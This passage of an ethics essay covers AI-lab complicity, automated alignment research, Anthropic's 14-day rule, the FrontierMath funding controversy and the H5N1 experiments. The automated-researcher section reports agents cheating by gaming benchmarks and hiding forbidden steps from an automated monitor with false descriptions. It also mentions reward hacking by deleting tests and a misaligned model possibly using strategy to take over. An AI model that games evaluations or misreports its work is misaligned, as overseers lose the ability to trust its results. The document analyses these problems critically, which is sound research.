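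The difference between the two jobs helps reconcile the two decisions. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and it is hard to see how he could have continued while believing that the companies were going too fast. Carlsmith could believe the same and still think that a better description of Claude's character would reduce the danger. Anthropic can replace a pretraining researcher, so the resignation may have slowed it very little. The public statement may have mattered more. It reached over 100 million people overnight, and two current employees publicly agreed with it, according to AP. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

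### A safety researcher, a capability researcher and an executive

The distinction between formal and material cooperation applies only if Anthropic is doing something wrong. If Anthropic lowers the total risk, its staff may be doing nothing wrong by working there. The distinction becomes relevant if critics are right that it is wrong to build ever more powerful systems that nobody knows how to control.

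A safety researcher who wants the company to slow down does not share its aim, so her cooperation is material. If she studies how Claude represents facts, and would do the same work at a university with the same access, her help is fairly remote. It is more proximate if she runs the tests that clear a model for release, and on the NCBC's definition it might even be immediate if no release could happen without them. In either case she needs a proportionate reason, and preventing serious accidents could be one. She should worry if the company uses every result she produces to sell the next model and never to delay one, because her denial that she shares its aim would then become harder to believe, like that of the judge who hears only divorce cases.

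Whether the capability researcher's cooperation is formal depends on how one describes the wrong. If the wrong is risking human extinction, he does not want that outcome, and neither does anyone else at the company. If the wrong is building a system that nobody can control, he intends to do it, so his cooperation is formal even if he hopes that the system will turn out well. The second description seems fairer, because he is paid to build the system. He may also be more than complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, since the team that trains the model looks more like a group of joint wrongdoers.

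An executive who decides to train the model is making his own decision, not cooperating with someone else's wrong, so he has to show that the benefits are large enough and that no safer course would achieve them. He can say that he regrets the risk and is not using it as a means to anything. But he can also postpone training, as Amodei did in November, which makes it harder for him than for his staff to argue that others leave him no choice. If his company's progress pushes a reckless rival to go faster, he also contributes materially to what the rival does, and he needs a proportionate reason for that as well.

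Doing dangerous work does not by itself make any of the three a covert cooperator. Anthropic says publicly that it builds frontier models and that they could be catastrophic, and some of its employees describe the danger more bluntly than its critics do. An executive who told investors that the company would stay behind the frontier, while already planning to lead it, would be hiding something they needed to know. The evidence about Anthropic's early investors does not show that anyone did this. At most, it shows that the investors got an impression that later proved wrong, and that the company may have been slow to correct it.

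## AI systems that do safety research, and a rule that exempts them

A company can usually tell its safety researchers from its capability researchers, because it hired them for different jobs. It can't do this with an AI model like Claude, which can study deception in one task and help train its own successor in the next.

AI companies have a good reason to want models that do safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can do as much to speed up alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They built AI agents to work on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.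 The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could also test and improve the methods people use to check AI work, which would make it safer to hand over more of that work.

Building AI systems that do safety research is the hardest kind of safety research to classify. To make a model less deceptive, an automated researcher has to read the literature, design an experiment, write the training code and judge whether the result is real. It needs the same skills to make a model better at programming, so anyone who builds a good automated safety researcher has also built most of an automated capability researcher.

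### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they wrote as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small, openly available models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
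| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
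| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of earlier research by four other agents, and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agent knew which three to five benchmarks would determine its score but never saw the test questions. It was not allowed to copy good behaviour from itself or any larger model.

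For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on the k benchmarks, which is the k-th root of their product. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent cannot score well by solving only the easy part of a problem.

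According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on another benchmark, which the agents did not know about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team later gave the paper a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They also dropped the word "reliably" and now write that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. In the first version, they claimed that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. They now attribute that decision to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is fairer because people choose the benchmarks and another AI model grades some of the answers.

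### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out and scored in the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each costs $128, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

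Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it did, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Suppose 150 methods each truly close 50% of the gap, and random variation typically moves each measurement up or down by 3 points. The best of them will then appear to close about 58%.

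On deception, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic's most striking figures make the difference look larger. They show the automated researchers closing 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six people's proposals, good and bad.

The experiment shows that agents can search quickly and cheaply once someone has chosen a good set of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that they have better research judgment. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used a single published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents, which suggests that repeated testing mattered more than the starting point.

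### A safety check that ignores capability gains

Chen and colleagues checked every method for losses in general capability, but not for gains. They rejected a method if the model scored clearly below the original model on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. If the original model scored 60% on the knowledge test, a method that lowered the score to 45% would probably fail, while one that raised it to 75% would pass.

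This makes sense if the worry is that a model will become safe by becoming useless, but it also means we cannot learn the capability externality of the accepted methods from the study. The software's externality is easier to see. Anthropic published the software so that others could align their own models, but its search procedure does not depend on what the benchmarks measure. If programming tests replaced the deception tests, it would search for ways to make models better at programming.

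The team also tried the approach on a product. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and its best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The result covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole. If the result holds up, it would also let a company finish a new model sooner and more cheaply, as RLHF did.

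### How much AI already speeds up research

Companies are using the same models to advance AI in general. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI's plan for an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, so one system would do both capability and safety research. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026.

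METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The central finding, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, so on a simple reading Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Models still mostly assist human researchers. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

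Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a legitimate ground for secrecy, like withholding a trick that gets models to produce weapon recipes. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the redaction it explains, since the same details would help Anthropic's competitors whatever the motive for redacting them.

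### Mistakes that nobody notices

AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, in which case safety research would fall behind. A capability researcher can usually find out whether a model writes better programs by running the programs. Much of safety research has no such test, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated work in those areas could look convincing but contain critical errors, even if no model is trying to sabotage it. The company would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

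People make such errors too. A summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, gives four reasons to expect worse from AI:

- Training pushes models towards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.
- The mistakes may not resemble human ones.
- The solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate.
- Models that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is worth less than a second person's.

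Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem. Even so, when they had a model read the records of 1,601 attempts, it found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some built training data to imitate the benchmark. Others described their own work falsely, hiding a forbidden step so that their method would pass the automated review.

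### Speeding up the abilities that safety research needs

Some safety researchers conclude that models need to get better at what they call conceptual reasoning. This is reasoning about questions, like those in philosophy, where answers are hard to check because nobody can look them up or compute them. Ordinary capability research will probably produce this skill late. If it came earlier, companies could hand safety research to a model that was good at the work but still too weak to be very dangerous. A similar proposal is to improve models' strategic judgment, so that they recognise when self-improvement has become too risky and help people arrange a pause. Its proponents admit that a misaligned model could use better strategy to take over.

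These plans apply differential technological development to the abilities of a single model, but it is doubtful that those abilities can be separated. Capability researchers also have to decide which experiment deserves a month of computing and how to interpret a confusing result, so they too would welcome a model with good judgment. Training a model in one skill can also improve others. For example, training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a request produced better answers, and this seemingly small trick helped inspire the reasoning models that companies sell today. Even if a team found a method that improved only a model's philosophical reasoning, a company could try the same method on research skills.

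The plans also leave less time for people who cannot speed up their work. If a project brings dangerous capabilities forward by two months, anyone negotiating a treaty, or developing equipment to verify one, loses two months, however much time the project saves for automated safety research.

Another objection applies even if the side effects are small. Before a company hands its safety research to a model, that model needs to be honest as well as skilled, and today's models still flatter users and sometimes mislead them. Models will probably become skilled enough anyway as they grow, but it is much less clear that they will become honest. A researcher who wants the handover to go well could therefore work on honesty directly, with less risk of speeding up other capabilities. I find this persuasive for now, but it would be a weaker objection if models became trustworthy while their conceptual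 reasoning lagged behind.

Defenders sometimes reply that a small safety team is unlikely to speed up companies that spend billions on capability. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve, because the companies could use the improvement too. A better reply would be an example of someone improving one narrow ability in a language model by a method that does not work for other abilities.

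### The 14-day rule

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that depends on telling the two kinds of research apart. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at developing future models. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, so the model can start on it once it passes internal assessments. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one.

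Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to impose a longer version on every frontier company. Under his proposal, which Lifland quotes in full, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to enhance future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei presents this as a way to draw a line between two extremes. He does not want to forbid routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have relied on for years. But he thinks no company should allow a model to build its successor with no human involvement.

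Lifland's group estimates that the 14-day rule, if a company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the longer wait is a good start but not long enough, and sees the 14-day rule partly as useful practice.

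The difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait matters more because Anthropic now trains models so quickly. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, about one every four to six weeks. A 14-day wait takes up a third to a half of that interval. During a 90-day wait, Anthropic might finish two newer models before researchers could use the first for capability research.

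### Three tasks

Anthropic's rule covers research *aimed at* making future models more capable. The proposed law, read literally, forbids using a model to *enhance* them. The first wording turns on what the researchers intend and the second on what their work does, which is the distinction that double effect relies on. It can change the answer for particular tasks:

| Task for the new model | Under Anthropic's rule | Under the proposed law, read literally |
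|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | Allowed | Allowed in most cases |
| Improving reward signals | Allowed if the aim is alignment | Forbidden if the next model learns more from them |
| Debugging training code | Forbidden, unless the aim is safety | Forbidden if the next model trains on the code |

Security is the easiest case. If the new model finds a vulnerability that thieves could use to steal its weights, fixing it doesn't make later models more capable. Some security work is less clear-cut. According to Mathur, Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, to make its systems more secure. If a replacement runs faster than the original, every later training run benefits.

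Reward signals are the scores that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. If a model gets a point whenever its program passes a test, and it discovers that it can get the point by deleting the test, it will learn to cheat. If the new Claude repairs the scoring so that only working programs earn the point, the next model will cheat less and become a better programmer. This repair is a clear example of work that is both safety research and capability research. Anthropic treats such work as alignment work, and Mathur lists strengthening its reinforcement learning environments among the steps it is taking to improve alignment.

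A company uses much of the same code to train a model to be capable and to train it to be honest, so debugging that code can help with both. If a fault wastes a fifth of the computing in a training run, fixing it gives the company a quarter more useful computing for the same money, which looks like capability research. But a team that finds the fault during an alignment run can truthfully say that it was trying to make alignment training work, even though the next capability run will also use the repaired code.

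### What a label is worth

Suppose a project would take the old model 100 days and the new one 50. If the team calls it safety research, they can start with the new model at once and finish on day 50. If they call it capability research, they have to use the old model for the first 14 days, which completes 14% of the work. The new model then needs another 43 days to do the rest, so the project finishes on day 57, seven days later than it would have as safety research.

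Under a 75-day wait, the same team would finish on day 87 or 88, and the safety label would save it more than five weeks. A longer wait slows capability research more, but it also gives people a stronger reason to call that research safety work.

When a project can honestly be described as either capability or safety research, a team in a hurry will tend to choose the description that lets it start. Some of the people whom Anthropic recently moved to safety work came from its capability teams. Someone who improved reward signals last month as capability research may do very similar work this month as alignment research. That work may be exactly what safety needs, and there is no evidence that anyone has abused the exemption, but an outsider can learn very little from the label.

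The exemption is worth keeping. It puts protection first in a small way by giving safety researchers two weeks with the newest model before capability researchers can use it, and safety researchers have to study a model to find out whether it is dangerous. It would be better to apply the waiting period to results as well as tasks. The new Claude could repair a reward signal on the first day, and Anthropic could use the repair to study cheating, but not to train a more capable model until the 14 days were over. Labeling work as safety research would then bring much less advantage. Urgent security fixes could still go into use at once. Proposals to limit the computing that companies use for AI research face the same difficulty of telling capability work from safety work, and one of them tries to define "capabilities activities" in advance.

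### Who checks

TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Amodei's essay, points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where a project falls, but the post finds no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days, or to keep or publish a log of the jobs that use the new model. It criticises his experiment by quoting his own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

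Anthropic has outside evaluators who could do the checking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as now working inside the company. They would need to see the list of jobs, the team's reason for each exemption, and whether the results went into the next model.

Chen and colleagues have already built part of such a check. Before any of their agents could train a model, an automated monitor compared the agent's written description of its method with its code and rejected the method if the two differed materially. A similar monitor could catch a capability project with a false description. It would not help with the reward signal, because that is accurately described as alignment research. Someone would have to decide how to count it, and at present that decision would fall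 to a person who works for Anthropic.

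## FrontierMath and the sponsor its contributors were not told about

AI companies also pay outside organisations to build tests for their models. In 2024 OpenAI commissioned 300 difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The problems became the core of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, and many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the problems and would own them.

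Critics made three complaints, often together: that a good test of capability helps developers raise it, that OpenAI had an unfair advantage on this test, and that the mathematicians had not been able to give informed consent. The complaint about consent has by far the strongest evidence.

### From the launch to the apology

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so that their answers could not have been in any model's training data. Two days later, Eric, Rute and McGuinness (2024) discussed the launch in *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema*, a thread on a mathematicians' chat server. One participant passed on an assurance from the benchmark's creators that they took "data contamination very seriously". Rute asked what Epoch was and why it had made the benchmark, and nobody in the thread could tell him.

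On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, a new reasoning model, and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The first public sign of the connection came the same day, when Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

Few people noticed until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied there that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The press had reported the story by 21 January, and by 24 January Epoch had published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

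According to that account, OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else.

The holdout set was meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently. Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong gave the impression that the set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. According to the fuller account, Epoch was still finalising it. So in December nobody outside OpenAI had used it to confirm o3's score.

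Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Readers urged him to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI kept the promise, and developers often train on test data without noticing.

Epoch also gave two accounts of why it had kept quiet. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch later said that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name, but then Epoch could have told every mathematician the most important fact, that an AI company was paying, before they began. It told only some of them, without naming the company.

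### Whether a good test speeds up the thing it measures

Machine-learning researchers make progress largely by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how good each model was, but too late to change it. A company with its own copy can test every version during development and adjust its methods. It could also use the written solutions to check a system that grades each step of a model's reasoning, and that grader could help train other models. The verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, did not rule out these uses, because none of them requires training a model on the problems.

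How useful a benchmark is for guiding development depends on how many of its problems a model can already solve. A model that scores 2% on 300 problems gets six right. A change that raises the score to 3% adds three more, which could easily be luck. Small models, which researchers prefer for cheap experiments, would have solved almost nothing in late 2024. At 25% the score is more informative, though it would still typically vary by about 2.5 percentage points from one set of 300 similar problems to another. FrontierMath was therefore a poor guide to development when Epoch launched it and a better one later. By April 2025, according to Scientific American, Glazer had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions.

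The dates also make it unlikely that the benchmark helped much in developing o3. Epoch began creating the problems in about September 2024, and OpenAI announced the model in December. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", though his statement covers only those two models. The contractor who started the discussion had repeated a rumour that OpenAI used the problems to check its models during development, and conceded that this was misleading if McAleese was right.

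A common defence is that OpenAI could easily have hired mathematicians itself. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is little for a company of that size. If OpenAI would otherwise have built a private test, Epoch's involvement sped up capability very little, and the public got scores for many companies' models that it would not otherwise have seen. But this assumes that the same mathematicians would have worked for OpenAI directly. If some of them would have refused, Epoch's reputation helped OpenAI get work that it could not have bought itself.

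Even people who accept that the benchmark sped up AI development disagree about whether it did more harm than good. One commenter thought informing the world about AI progress was probably worth some acceleration. A critic replied that the information would do little good, because Epoch avoided discussing the risks publicly and so did not explain why the scores mattered.

Epoch could have kept most of the public benefit by not sharing the problems and running every test itself, though this would have cost more. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, estimated that OpenAI had spent about $400,000 running o3 on a different benchmark, as much as two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch. OpenAI could still, in principle, have recovered the questions from its own server records when Epoch tested its models, but it would have been much harder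 for OpenAI to use the problems every day.

### Whether OpenAI had an unfair advantage

OpenAI had access to FrontierMath that its competitors lacked. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about claims of human-level AI, who called on OpenAI to say how much of an advantage this had given it and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training when the article appeared.

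In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that even the holdout set was a sham, because OpenAI would have the 50 questions in advance and could find mathematicians to solve them, just as Epoch could. He compared the company to a rich student who gets the exam in advance and plenty of help preparing answers, while everyone else sees the questions on the day.

The holdout set stopped OpenAI from copying Epoch's solutions, but Romer is right that it could not stop OpenAI from obtaining its own. OpenAI therefore had an opportunity to cheat, but neither Romer nor Marcus showed that it did. Glazer believed that the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score before running its own test. Romer replied that a technology company can profit from a lie that lasts only long enough to win a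 market. His argument is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's reputation, but it is not evidence that the o3 score was false.

Part of the suspicion came from how large the jump in scores looked, but that had an ordinary explanation in how the tests were run. As a participant in the chat thread pointed out, Epoch had obtained the earlier scores of 2% or less with one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI had run o3 with far more computing, so the scores were not comparable, whoever owned the problems.

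The benchmark was also easier than its publicity suggested. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of a mathematics olympiad, half were harder, and only the last quarter fit famous mathematicians' descriptions of the problems as extremely difficult. Glazer said that of the problems AI models had solved, about 40% came from the easiest group, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest. If those shares held for o3, it had solved about 40% of the easiest problems, 25% of the middle ones and 10% of the hardest. That is still impressive, but a reader who knew only the headline score and the mathematicians' descriptions would have expected all the solved problems to be extremely difficult.

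A later test of a Google system shows that a fairer procedure was possible. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the problems into the system and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4, a record at the time. Tier 4 is a set of research-level questions that Epoch added after the original three tiers. The score is hard to compare with others because the system had no limit on computing, but it could not be explained by the developers having seen the questions in advance.

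### What the mathematicians agreed to

Epoch had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and asked them not to discuss their problems by email or write them up in common online editors, to keep the problems secret. According to the contractor's post, most contributors concluded that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. That was a natural conclusion, since forbidding email would seem odd if an AI company was going to receive the whole collection.

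People can give informed consent only if they know the facts that could reasonably change their decision. For FrontierMath, those facts were who was paying, who would own the problems and who could use them. A mathematician who worried about AI might have been happy to help the public follow its progress but unwilling to give a leading developer a tool for its own research. A mathematician without that worry might still have asked OpenAI for more than the few hundred dollars per problem that Epoch reportedly paid, because people often accept less from a non-profit.

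Several commenters were sure that some contributors would have declined if they had known about the sponsor. One mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath had guessed from the beginning that a company, probably OpenAI, was behind the project, and thought the work had a worse balance of safety and capability than other research. The mathematician drafted an email withdrawing but never sent it, and later decided that staying had been right because the experience was useful.

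Contributors should have been told about the sponsor even if some could guess who it was, because a guess would not reveal that the sponsor would own the problems and have nearly all the solutions. Consent also should not depend on how suspicious a person is. The mathematician who guessed could at least weigh whether to contribute to the sponsor's project, while colleagues who took the secrecy rules at face value had no reason to consider the question.

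The contract only partly explains why Epoch did not tell contributors about OpenAI. Epoch could mention an AI company from the start and could name OpenAI after 20 December, but it had still not told them when the contractor's post appeared in January. One commenter suggested that the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have been the ones who negotiated with OpenAI. Another suspected that Epoch had expected some people to refuse. Epoch's public statements do not settle which of them was right, but Besiroglu did not defend the result, writing that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

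This complaint does not depend on the other two. Even if OpenAI never opened the files and the benchmark did only good, contributors would still have made their decision without facts that Epoch knew, some of which it could have shared. An apology cannot give them that choice back, because OpenAI already had most of the problems by January.

### How close it came to covert cooperation

Epoch hid the beneficiary from the public until December and from many contributors until January. Hiding the beneficiary is one element of covert cooperation. Epoch did so mostly by omission, though one LessWrong reader thought hiding such information was very similar to lying.

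Covert cooperation also requires a harmful end, and it is much less clear that there was one here. OpenAI got a hard test and an impressive score for the launch of o3, and neither is wrong in itself. People who think faster AI progress endangers everyone may count any help to OpenAI as a contribution to harm, but then the size of the contribution matters, and for o3 it was probably small.

There is also no evidence that Epoch believed it was serving a harmful end. It knew who the sponsor was and what access it had. But Epoch said it aimed to help people understand what AI can do, and its freedom to publish results for every company's models fits that aim. If a manager at Epoch had thought that OpenAI's use of the problems would bring a catastrophe closer, and had concealed the sponsor to keep reluctant mathematicians on the project, that would have been covert cooperation. Outsiders would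 have seen much the same thing, so the conclusion that this was not covert cooperation rests partly on the absence of evidence about what Epoch's staff believed.

The contributors who knew nothing were not complicit in what OpenAI did with their problems, because they had no reason to suspect they were contributing to it, but the mathematician who guessed is closer to a material cooperator.

Epoch cannot fairly be accused of safetywashing either. FrontierMath, unlike the safety benchmarks whose scores turn out to track general capability, was presented only as a measure of mathematical ability. Some contributors seem to have thought of it as safety work anyway, because people worried about AI risk regarded Epoch as an ally and hoped the benchmark would give early warning of dangerous systems. Epoch benefited from their trust whether or not it shared that hope.

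### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also said it was contacting existing contributors individually. Readers had asked for legally binding commitments, but Epoch's statement contains none.

The public half of the promise is easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page states that OpenAI supports the project. Its *FrontierMath* page for a newer collection of problems that no human has solved names the funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. Our World in Data repeats the OpenAI disclosure beside its chart of FrontierMath results and adds that OpenAI's own models are among those tested. It is harder for outsiders to check what Epoch now tells mathematicians before they sign.

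FrontierMath also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a version released on 12 June 2026. That version has 338 problems, and Epoch AI says OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

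## Bird flu experiments and the Soviet Biopreparat programme

Biologists have argued about dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm, for much longer than AI researchers have. In 2011 two virologists reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals, and scientists argued for years over whether they should have done it and how much they should publish. Few people doubted the virologists' aims. Biopreparat, a network of institutes that the Soviet Union set up in 1974, said it worked on medicines and vaccines while it developed biological weapons. The bird flu dispute is mainly about whether openly described work was justified, whereas Biopreparat's weapons work was plainly unjustified but hard for outsiders to discover.

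### An airborne bird flu virus

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By 2011 doctors had confirmed several hundred human cases, more than half of them fatal, but the virus did not pass easily from person to person, and some virologists thought it never would. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both studies.

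Defenders said the work would protect people by showing governments that an H5N1 pandemic was possible, telling the teams who test wild birds and poultry which mutations to look for, and helping developers check vaccines and drugs in advance. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain of bird flu, though no natural strain had all of them. Natural strains might therefore have been evolving in that direction, which made a warning more valuable.

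According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier told a conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked, and called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Critics feared that someone would use the published papers to make a weapon, or that the virus would escape by accident. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* treats accidental release as the chief concern, because H5N1 did not spread through the air between people in nature and an escape could start a pandemic that might otherwise never have happened.

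### The board's advice and its reversal

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board advises the US government and has up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to law-enforcement experts. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says that nobody had previously withheld the results of a publicly funded project for this reason after the scientists had submitted them.

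In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds. Accidents in other laboratories that copied the work were at first a secondary concern. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the details.

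This advice could not reduce the risk of an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin, because the altered viruses already existed. Reviewers could have reduced that risk only by examining the proposals before the experiments began. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of the research, complains that nobody weighed its risks against its benefits at that stage. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), he points out that the US government commissioned its large study of the risks only after the controversy had started.

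The board reversed its advice at the end of March 2012, after Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers made clear that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered viruses through the air. Board members had also heard more about how the results could help with monitoring, and officials had found no practical way to share the missing details with some scientists and not others. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

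New facts are a good reason to change a decision, though the ferrets' survival is weak evidence that people would survive. The review was also less independent than it looked. NIH had paid for the experiments, and its staff ran the board's meetings. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had planned the March meeting to produce its result.

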